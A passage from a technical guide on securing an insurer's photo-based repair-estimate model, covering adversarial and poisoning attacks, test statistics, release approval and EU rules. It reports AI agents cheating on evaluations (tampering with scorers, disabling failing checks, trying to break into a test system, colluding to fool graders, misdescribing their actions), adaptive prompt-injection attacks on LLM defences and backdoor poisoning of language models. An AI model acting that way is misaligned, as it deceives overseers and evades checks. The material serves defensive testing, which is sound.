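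- **Label poisoning.** Each label records the centre, height and offset of a pedestrian. The attack changes only the centre. With a set probability, here 10%, it moves the centre to another object with many edges, such as a tree or streetlight. The model then learns to report streetlights as people.
- **FGSM.** This is the fast gradient sign method from the threat map, applied in a single step. Zhang and colleagues set ε, the change to each pixel, to 0.03, which is about 8 of 256 brightness levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1.
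- **DeepFool.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It treats the boundary between two answers as a flat surface near the image, calculates the shortest step to that surface and takes it. If the answer stays the same, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

For a model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a function f, each DeepFool step is

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

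Here ∇f(x) is the direction in which f grows fastest. The attack adds up the steps and goes slightly further to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The altered image is x′ = x + (1 + ξ) · r, where r is now the total of the steps and the overshoot ξ was also 0.03.

The researchers combined four defences. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels, so a single poisoned label has less influence. Early stopping ends training when validation results stop improving. Adversarial training used images altered in several small FGSM steps. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the answers of a larger one.

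They measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. A detector could lower its miss rate by reporting people everywhere, so researchers measure the miss rate at nine fixed rates of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image, and average the results on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the miss rates in per cent for clearly visible and heavily hidden pedestrians.

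| Condition | Visible, no defence | Visible, four defences | Hidden, no defence | Hidden, four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Label poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
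| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

The defences helped against every attack, and they helped most against combined attacks. Without an attack, they raised the miss rate for visible pedestrians from 9.9% to 11.4%, or about 15 more missed people per thousand. For small figures, which are usually further away, the rate rose from 11.3% to 14.0%. A car maker would have to weigh these extra misses in everyday driving against protection from attacks that may never happen.

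Stronger protection cost much more. In a separate comparison, the undefended model settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the training data. With adversarial training at a strength of 0.02 it settled at 16.35% after 320 passes, and at 0.04 it reached 23.65% after 450. (These figures start from a different baseline than the table, so they do not fit together exactly.)

The protected system also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. The checks on incoming images, which add 5 to 8 milliseconds, seem a more likely cause than adversarial training, to which Zhang and colleagues partly attribute such delays. A model of the same size does the same amount of calculation however it was trained.

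In the published results, "SecMLOps" means the four defences used together. The experiment therefore shows that these defences work against these attacks, but not that the framework's eight roles and planning stages made the system safer. Early stopping and adversarial training alone sometimes did at least as well as all four together, so a team should test whether it needs every defence it adds.

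### The 80% pass mark

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance, with ε and ξ up to 0.03, before it goes into production. A fixed threshold is useful because it keeps a tired team from debating the standard the day before release. But the rule does not define "performance", and whether a model passes depends on the definition.

If performance means the share of visible pedestrians found, the undefended model scores 90.1% without an attack, and 80% of that is 72.1%. The defended model passes, finding 85.1% under FGSM and 81.9% under DeepFool. If performance means the miss rate, a comparable limit would be 9.9 / 0.8 = 12.4%, and the defended model fails, missing 14.9% under FGSM and 18.1% under DeepFool. The first definition allows a model to miss 27.9% of visible pedestrians, nearly three times the 9.9% that the undefended model misses without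 an attack.

A limit set as a percentage of the baseline is also lower for a model with a poor baseline. A model that finds only 80% of pedestrians without an attack would have to find just 64% under attack. The insurer should state its limit in absolute terms, as in the 1% of claims above, and set a separate limit for accuracy without an attack.

Another problem is that limiting ξ in DeepFool does not keep the alteration small. Unlike ε in FGSM, which limits how far each pixel can change, ξ limits only how far the attack goes beyond the decision boundary, and the change needed to reach that boundary can be any size. A better test would measure how large a change is needed to make the model fail, or limit the total change.

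FGSM is also an easy test for this model, because the model's adversarial training used a stronger, multi-step version of the same attack, although with smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their three attacks may not represent all threats. A pass shows that the model withstands those attacks at those settings, but an attacker who knows the defences can choose other attacks or settings.

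### Attacks designed around a defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

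In the automated attacks, a program proposes several attack texts, scores how close each comes to its goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. Stored attacks on this and a similar defence succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but this search raised the rate above 95%. One successful text described the harmful action as a step that the system required before it could fulfil the request. Repeating the request did not help, because the harmful action now seemed to be part of it.

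A defence called MELON runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action again, the instruction for it must have come from the outside text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence. With one, it found texts that told the model to ignore the planted instruction during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

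On a selection of cases, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants in a public contest together succeeded in all of them. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, because attack programs can learn to fool an AI grader instead of the defence.

The insurer can apply the same idea to photos. Suppose the team adds a detector for edited images, and it catches every altered photo in the stored set. An adaptive attacker would look for a photo x′ that makes

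P(x′) − λ · D(x′)

as large as possible, where P is the estimated price, D is the detector's suspicion score and λ is the importance he gives to avoiding the detector. He has to fool both models at once, which may be harder, but the stored photos cannot show how much harder. A fair test also has to include everything that happens to a photo on its way to the model, such as resizing and compression.

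Nasr and colleagues give the attacker almost unlimited computing power because they want to measure the defence itself. A fraudster may find an attack worthwhile even for a €1,400 claim, because a day on a rented processor usually costs far less than that and he can reuse a method that works. The team could report success rates for 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, so that the managers can see what a limit on uploads would achieve.

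### Repeated prompt-injection tests

If the insurer used a hosted language model, the team would test for prompt injection by adding instructions to garages' cost estimates and checking whether the payment changes. Comparing the payments with and without the instructions is more reliable than asking another language model whether the answer looks suspicious.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so trying each attack once is not enough. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in simulated offices, banks and travel services, and attackers hid instructions in its emails and files. The attackers' five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's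 files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each attack to 80% after 25.

The average success rate after 25 tries was only 80% because attacks nearly always worked on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If every task had had the same 57% chance on each independent try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded on each task. A team therefore cannot calculate the effect of repeated attempts from a single average. It has to measure each task separately, and it should give more weight to a planted instruction that releases money than to one that changes the wording of a letter.

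The choice of attacks made an even bigger difference. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings.

Newer models resist attacks better, but some attacks still succeed. In a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at the lowest rate, about one attempt in 330 succeeds, and a dishonest garage could send that many estimates in a year.

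A low average success rate can also hide a few very effective attacks, and real attackers share the attacks that work and drop the rest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. A test set that the researchers built from these data had a success rate near 100% against every agent they tested.

Stored attacks are still useful in every round of testing, especially if the team chooses them well. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that, in a later contest with 13 models, attacks that had beaten resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. The insurer should therefore collect attacks that succeeded against resistant models and add new ones before each gate.

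### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team attacks 50 claims and every attack fails. If the true success rate of attacks is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 5.8%. Therefore, even if attackers can fool the model on almost 6% of claims, all 50 attacks would fail in about one test out of twenty.

For n attempts without a success, the highest rate that is still plausible by this standard is

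p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The insurer chose 300 claims for this reason. Its pass mark is 1%, and 300 failed attacks are just enough to support it. The plausible limit rises to about 1.6% if one attack succeeds and to about 2.6% if three do, even though three out of 300 is exactly 1%. The team can accept a few successes only if it tests more claims.

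The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the model will face. Testing 300 versions of one photo of a Volkswagen reveals little about how the model handles vans, so the insurer counts claims and treats the 50 versions of each photo as one attempt. The calculation also covers only the attack in the test, so failed pixel changes, however many, provide no evidence about painted dents.

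### The best of twenty candidates

Keeping the model with the best result creates another statistical problem, because that result may be partly due to chance. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each of which attackers can fool 10% of the time, and tests each with 100 attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 per model, but in roughly 70% of such comparisons, at least one model will have 5 or fewer.

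If the team picks that model and reports a rate of 5%, it has halved the reported risk without making anything safer. The same error builds up gradually when the team adjusts one model over twenty rounds and keeps every change that lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues compared many defence settings against the same three attacks and describe no separate final test, so their best figures are probably somewhat too good.

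The team therefore needs a final security test with photos and attacks that were not used to choose the model. It runs this test once, and only on the model it intends to release. If the model fails and the team changes it, those photos become part of the development data, and the next final test needs new ones. The insurer could set aside three groups of 300 claims at the start, which would allow for two failures.

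An attacker who tries many edited photos and finds one that gets past the finished model can usually reuse it, because the model gives the same output for the same photo. The team's choice among candidate models is less dependable, because a model that scored best by luck will do worse on the next test.

### Retesting after compression

Storing a model's numbers at lower precision (quantisation) leaves most answers the same, but it slightly changes each number and the boundaries between answers. A photo that previously fell just short of raising the estimate by €200 may now raise it by that much.

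Zhang and colleagues report that their quantised models kept 94% of their resistance to attack and that quantisation reduced the delay added by the defences to 8%. This trade-off suits many systems, but a model that barely passed its security tests before quantisation could fail them afterwards. They also do not explain how they calculated the 94%, so another team should not assume that its own models would lose the same amount of resistance.

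Rounding can also make a model look safer than it is. Attacks such as FGSM use small, smooth changes in the output to work out how to alter a photo, and rounding can disrupt those changes. A fraudster can get around this by preparing his photo on an uncompressed copy of the model. The insurer should therefore test the compressed model both by attacking it directly and by using photos that fooled the uncompressed version.

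The final test should therefore use the exact file that will go live, inside the real app. Changing the image-resizing software or the chip can have similar effects, so the team should finalize both before the test.

### Evaluations run by AI agents

If the insurer asks a coding agent to lower the success rate of edited photos overnight, the agent might improve the model. It could also lower the rate by shortening the attack, counting crashed attacks as failures or training the model on the test photos.

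Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

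| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating rates at the insurer could differ because its tasks are different. If an agent cheats in 8% of runs, it has an 81% chance of cheating at least once in 20 independent experiments. Even at 0.8%, the chance is 15%. The team then looks for the best of the 20 scores, which is where a successful cheat is most likely to appear.

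Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although four models cheated more.

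Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that should have been isolated worked together to fool an automated scorer.

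The insurer should therefore make cheating difficult instead of relying on the agent's honesty. Much of what follows is based on practices that CAISI adopted after finding cheating in its own tests.

- **Separate the scoring.** The agent hands over a model file, and a machine it cannot reach runs the attacks and returns a score. If some test files have to stay on the agent's machine, the scoring program restores the originals first.
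- **Limit the feedback.** The agent gets a few scores a day and never sees the final test set. Each score reveals a little about the test photos, so unlimited scores would let it adapt the model to them.
- **Remove the answers.** CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Old versions of the code and saved results can reveal answers too.
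- **Cut off the internet.** CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. The insurer can install the packages the agent needs beforehand.
- **Add hidden checks.** One model "fixed" a program by switching off the check that had failed. Extra tests that the agent does not know about can expose such tricks.
- **Review the logs.** Several AI reviewers can search for suspicious steps, and a person can then read the cases they flag. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they knew the intended solution.

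NIST now offers some developers a similar arrangement. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency provides the data, measures and scoring, starting with models that process images and text. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety videos, so the insurer has to organise its own blind test. An employee outside the team could keep the 900 reserved claims, run the final test and report only whether the model passed. If it failed, the employee could describe the type of failure without handing over the photos.

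## Approving release and reassessing after each change

After the final test, somebody has to decide whether the insurer may pay claims based on the model's estimates. By then, the team should have decided how to handle most of the risks. AIST calls for a decision on security risks when the requirements analysis, the external specification, the test plan and the test results are each approved. Each time, the people responsible decide whether to add a protection, transfer the risk to another party or accept it. The release decision concerns the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place.

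### Who decides, and on what evidence

The decision-maker needs evidence about the exact version that will go live, including the hash of the model file, the final accuracy and security test results, the record of origins, and the ranked threats with the reasons for their order. She also needs a list of what nobody tested, such as photos of somebody else's car, because marking "photo fraud" as passed would hide that gap. The operating staff should show that they can stop payments and restore the previous model, ideally by rehearsing both.

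AIST describes accepting a risk as a management decision but does not say which manager should make it. The model's builders should not make it, because they would not pay for the fraud. The insurer's head of claims could accept a fraud loss that her budget can cover, and the board could accept a larger one. Customers would suffer most of the harm from a leak of photos, so the head of claims should not judge that risk only by its cost to the company, and the person responsible for customers' data should also have to agree to accept it.

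### Conditions for release

The decision-maker can also approve a release with conditions. Each condition needs a number and a consequence, or staff will gradually stop following it. For example, "An adjuster reviews some claims" is too vague. A better condition is "An adjuster reviews a random tenth of small claims, and automatic payments stop if her queue exceeds two days", because everyone then knows what to do if she falls ill and claims build up.

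Approval could also depend on a limit on queries. AIST suggests restricting how often each user can access the system and suspending users who send suspicious inputs. It recommends attack-detection programs only as a second line of defence, because attackers may find inputs that evade them. The insurer should count uploads per bank account and device as well as per customer account, since a fraudster can easily open more customer accounts.

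A third condition is that staff can quickly restore an earlier model, called the rollback version. Many teams start with a canary release, in which the new model handles only a small share of real cases. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes returning to the old model if the new one fails in the canary release, if the data turns out to be corrupted, or if the new model does worse than a trivial rule that always gives the most common answer. For the insurer, that rule would estimate every repair at the average price.

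Restoring the old model does not repair the data, so if the insurer retrains on the same photos a month later, it will get the same bad model and have to roll back again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* therefore adds a waiting period after each rollback. If corrupted data caused the rollback, nothing can override the wait, but if the new model was merely inaccurate, strong signs of a real change in the data can end the wait early. The team also has to test the rollback version against attacks it has learned about since that model's release, because an old model may have a weakness that the new one fixed.

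### Writing down the accepted risk

A sentence such as "the remaining fraud risk is acceptable" gives nobody a way to find out later whether it was true. A useful record includes the expected loss, the assumptions behind it and an observation that would prove them wrong. The insurer's record for edited photos could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer edits a photo to get a higher payment |
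| Version | Hash of the model file, version of the app, payment limit of €1,500 |
| Evidence | No successful attack on 300 claims, so the true rate could still be 1%; no evidence on painted dents |
| Accepted loss | €10,000 a year, or 20 successful attempts that gain €500 each |
| Assumptions | 2,000 attempts a year; 50 versions of each photo; no estimate before the customer files |
| Conditions | Adjuster reviews a random tenth of small claims; previous model ready to restore |
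| Accepted by | Head of claims, with the date; expires after 12 months |
| Reopen if | The adjuster finds three or more edited photos in a quarter |

The last entry follows from the accepted loss. Twenty successful attempts a year are five a quarter, so a random tenth of the claims should contain 0.5 of them on average. If the cases are independent, three or more would occur by chance in only about 1.4% of quarters. Three cases therefore suggest that the real loss is well above €10,000. Finding none doesn't suggest that the loss is within that limit, because the adjuster may be unable to see the edits.

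The expiry date matters because attackers improve even if the insurer changes nothing. AIST recommends reviewing all protections at least once a year, starting with the most feasible ones. It also warns that an assessment on an unrealistic scale is likely to degenerate.

### Retraining with and without a gate

The record describes one version of the model, but the insurer plans to retrain it every few months. AIST sets different requirements for retraining in the development environment and for automatic learning in operation.

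If the team retrains in the development environment, it should decide before the system goes live how often to update, how to collect and label the new data, when to drop old data and which test results allow an update. It also has to decide what to do if the new model is better overall but gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. AIST's requirements depend on the level of risk. For the insurer's supervised trial, at level 0.1, the team mainly has to plan how it would respond to a noticeable loss of quality. At level 1, which the insurer reaches with automatic payments, the team has to test each update on operational data, the original test set and a regularly renewed test set.

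With automatic learning, a new version takes effect without a person testing it first. Some systems that process continuous streams of data or recognise speech work this way. An attacker can then see results sooner and avoid human checks. If the insurer's model learned from every paid claim, a fraudster could submit a photo, see the next day whether the model estimated a higher cost for similar damage, and adjust his next photo. With monthly retraining and tests, he would wait weeks for each result, and the team could remove his photos before the new version took effect.

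AIST replaces the missing gate with several technical limits:

- Before release, the team works out how badly the model could deteriorate and what that would do to the rest of the system.
- Other software keeps the output within a normal range.
- A monitor outside the learning system can stop it or return it to an earlier state.
- At level 1, the system checks each new version before using it and suspends updates if quality drops. The team must also be able to make corrections offline.

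These limits work better against accidents than against a careful attacker. If the software rejects estimates above €1,500, a fraudster can still push a €900 estimate up to €1,400. An automatic check finds only the problems its test cases cover, and it becomes useless if the system also learns from those cases. Repair prices change over months, so the insurer gains little from daily learning and should retrain in the development environment. It should also be wary of a pipeline that retrains every month and installs any model with a good enough score, because no person looks at the data or asks why the score changed.

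### Changes that reopen the assessment

The team can agree in advance on reassessment triggers, changes that oblige it to repeat part of the assessment.

| Trigger | Part to reopen | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | Origin of the data; who controls photos and labels; poisoning tests; attacks on the retrained model | A chain of garages starts sending bills |
| New base model or supplier update | Origin and safe loading; search for backdoors; all attacks on the model | The provider of a hosted model replaces the version in use |
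| More detailed output | Model extraction, membership inference and evasion through repeated queries | The app shows a price for each damaged part |
| Less human review | Likelihood and damage of every threat the reviewer could stop; conditions for release | The limit for automatic payments rises to €2,500 |
| Newly published attack | The attack tree, the likelihood estimates and the set of stored attacks | Researchers publish a way to fool models through photo compression |
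| Drift alarm | Recent data and labels, source by source; the decision to retrain | Estimates for vans rise faster than for other vehicles |
| Incident | The threat concerned, the assumptions that failed, and any other threat that relies on them | The adjuster finds three edited photos in a quarter |

Customers' new photos need checks even though they come from an existing source. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand call for verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

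Some changes happen gradually. AIST points out that data can become more sensitive during operation as new records reveal connections. For example, several years of dated photos of a driveway may show when a family is usually away, although a single photo reveals little. The yearly review should cover changes like this, as well as small changes that were harmless separately. A slightly higher payment limit, a slightly smaller review sample and a more detailed estimate could together make fraud much easier.

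### Reusing the parts that did not change

To reuse old results safely, the team has to know what each one depended on. It can record the dataset version, model hash, app version, level of human review and assumptions about the attacker with each result. After a change, the team repeats only the assessments that depended on what changed.

Suppose the app starts to show a price for each damaged part. The model file has the same hash, so the accuracy tests, the search for backdoors and the record of origins remain valid. But customers now learn more from each query, so the team has to repeat the tests for model extraction and for photos that a fraudster refines by trial and error. When a new chain of garages joins, the team can keep its analysis of the upload service and of access to the archive. But it will retrain the model on the new bills, so every attack test on the old model is out of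 date.

A component can also need a new assessment when only its surroundings change. Whenever a team reuses existing software, AIST requires an assessment in the new context. If the insurer used its photo checks for storm damage to houses, the code would be the same, but the types of fraud, the sums of money and the people in the photos would differ.

### Telling drift from slow poisoning

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relationship between the data and the right answer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship stays the same, for example when customers send more photos of electric cars. Software can often detect this from the inputs alone. In concept drift, the relationship itself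 changes, for example when the same dent costs 10% more to repair. Correcting for concept drift typically takes labelled data, and the insurer's labels are bills, which arrive weeks later or not at all.

Slow poisoning can weaken a model over several rounds of training even if no single round changes it much. *BEBP* (2018) describes such an attack on software that detects network intruders. The attacker finds examples that the current model accepts as normal but that lie close to the boundary with suspicious behaviour, and adds them to the data for the next round of training. The boundary moves slightly, and the attacker repeats the process with the new model. After several rounds, the software misses many attacks.

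At the insurer, estimates for one kind of damage might rise by 2% with each monthly update. If the team compares each model only with the previous one and allows a change of 3%, every update passes, but after a year a €900 estimate has become €1,141. The team should also compare each new model with the first approved one on the same photos, and explain the total difference.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This may help with a clumsy attacker, but *BEBP* describes a gradual attack, and legitimate changes can also be sudden, as when a hailstorm fills the archive with dented roofs overnight.

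A team cannot rely on automatic drift alarms alone to detect poisoning. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning. An attacker may also target the alarm. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them, so a team has to test the detector separately.

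To find the cause, the insurer needs information from outside the model.

| Check | Result that suggests drift | Result that suggests poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Break the change down by customer account, garage and device | It appears across many unrelated sources | It comes mainly from a few sources, or from accounts that share a device or bank account |
| Compare with outside prices | Parts or wages became more expensive | Nothing outside explains the rise |
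| Have an independent expert inspect a random sample of cars | Her figures match the recent bills | The bills are higher than her figures |
| Retrain without the suspicious group and test on verified claims | The estimates barely change | The estimates fall more than when the team leaves out a random group of the same size |

None of these results is proof. For example, a new garage that specialises in luxury cars would also produce a rise from a single source. But if the bills exceed the expert's figures and the accounts share a phone, the team has good reason to stop retraining and investigate. It can then remove the suspicious photos if it knows where each one came from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a signed record of data changes that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it.

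These checks are much weaker against a backdoor, because there may be no rise to investigate until the trigger appears. The team has to search the photos for possible triggers, such as the same sticker on cars from unrelated customers.

### What 50 accounts could do

The insurer receives 5,000 new photos a month. If 50 accounts send two each, they supply 100 photos, or 2% of the total. A limit on uploads would not stop them, because two photos is a normal number for an honest claim.

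How much this matters depends on what the photos show. Suppose each of the fraudsters' 100 photos comes with a bill that is €1,000 too high. If the insurer retrains on that month's photos, the average bill in the new data rises by only €20. But if all 100 show scratched van doors, and honest customers send 150 such photos a month, the fraudsters supply 40% of that group and raise its average bill by €400. The team should therefore check shares within each type of damage as well as in the whole dataset.

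The effect also depends on which data the insurer keeps. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes full-history retraining, which adds new data to the old, from a sliding window, which uses only recent data. The figures below assume that the insurer starts with 60,000 clean photos and that the attack continues at the same rate.

| Attack so far | Full history | Six-month window |
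|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 photos, 0.15% | 100 photos, 0.33% |
| 6 months | 600 photos, 0.67% | 600 photos, 2% |
| 12 months | 1,200 photos, 1% | 600 photos, 2% |

The full history has a lower share of poisoned photos than the window, but their number keeps growing. With the window, the poisoned photos disappear six months after the attack ends. The safer choice depends on whether the share or the number matters more.

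Most experiments with image models report poisoned data as a share of the training data, and 2% is well within the range they test. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses image classifiers trained on data that is 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned, because lower shares generally fail. At 1%, the trigger works only about 40% to 70% of the time in some of the models. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about images failed completely at 0.1%.

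Results for text vary just as much. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a standard poisoning rate of 2%. Its attack worked almost every time on film reviews at 1% or 2%, but on hate speech it failed at 0.5% and reached only 60% success at 10%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor certain simple types of model.

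In two experiments, backdoors had little effect on the results of ordinary accuracy tests. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), an image classifier kept an accuracy of 91% to 93% with up to 2% poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for a small add-on to a language model. The backdoor worked occasionally with 15 poisoned examples (2.7% of the training data) and almost every time with 50. Even with 50, a standard test showed no meaningful difference from a clean model.

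The models in these image experiments all choose a category or write text, whereas the insurer's model outputs a number. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that attackers can also put backdoors into image models that output numbers, and that defences built for classifiers do not work on them. One reason is that a classifier has a limited list of possible answers to check, while an attacker could make the insurer's model output any price.

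### Why 250 documents do not mean 250 photos

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that the share of poisoned training data can be the wrong measure of poisoning risk for language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it met the trigger.

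The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

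Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use a tool. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and it helped hide the backdoor. A more complex behaviour may need more examples, but this experiment and the 250-document one differ in too many ways to establish that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result concerned making fairly small models produce gibberish, and does not prove that an attacker could teach a leading model to steal data.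 Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

The finding does not apply directly to images. Souly and colleagues studied models that learn to continue text, while the insurer's model learns prices from photos, and its training usually repeats each photo many times. A trigger in a photo also varies with light, angle and distance, unlike a fixed phrase. The insurer therefore cannot conclude that 250 photos would be enough, or that 100 would be too few.

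The insurer's team can test on its own model whether an attacker needs more poisoned photos when the training set is larger. In an isolated copy of the training pipeline, the team could add 100, 300 or 1,000 photos with a certain sticker and an inflated bill to sets of 10,000 and 60,000 clean photos. Three training runs for each combination would make 18 runs. If the sticker starts to work at about the same number of poisoned photos in both sets, collecting more honest photos will not protect the insurer. The team would then have to keep poisoned photos out of the training data, for instance by using only claims with an independently verified bill. Until it has a result, the team should not dismiss 100 poisoned photos a month as too few to matter. If the model is retrained on all past data, 50 accounts that together submit 100 photos a month would contribute 1,200 in a year.

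## What laws and official guidance require, and at what stage

The insurer chose its own gates, tests and reassessment triggers, and the EU's AI Act requires very few of them. The Act's detailed risk management duties apply only to high-risk systems, do not start until December 2027 and do not cover most work on prototypes. Government guidance covers more of the project but is voluntary. However, EU data protection law and financial rules already apply to the insurer.

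### Which rules bind the insurer

The AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law. Putting into service includes a company's first use of its own system, so the insurer, which develops the model and uses it under its own name, is a provider. It is also a deployer, because its staff work with the model.

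Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of the second. Annex III also lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not repair estimates for cars. A model that produces such estimates is not a safety component either, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.

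The insurer's system is therefore probably not high-risk. The team should record its reasoning and have a lawyer check it. It should also reassess the system if it is given a new purpose, because the classification depends on what the system is for. If a sister company used the same damage estimates to price life insurance, that use would be high-risk even if nobody had changed the model.

Two other EU laws apply whatever the classification. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and to assess the impact in advance if their use of the data is likely to put people at high risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to review their risk scenarios at least once a year. They must also assess risk at each major change to their IT or to the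 processes that depend on it. Replacing the adjuster with automatic payments would probably count as such a change.

### When the high-risk duties start

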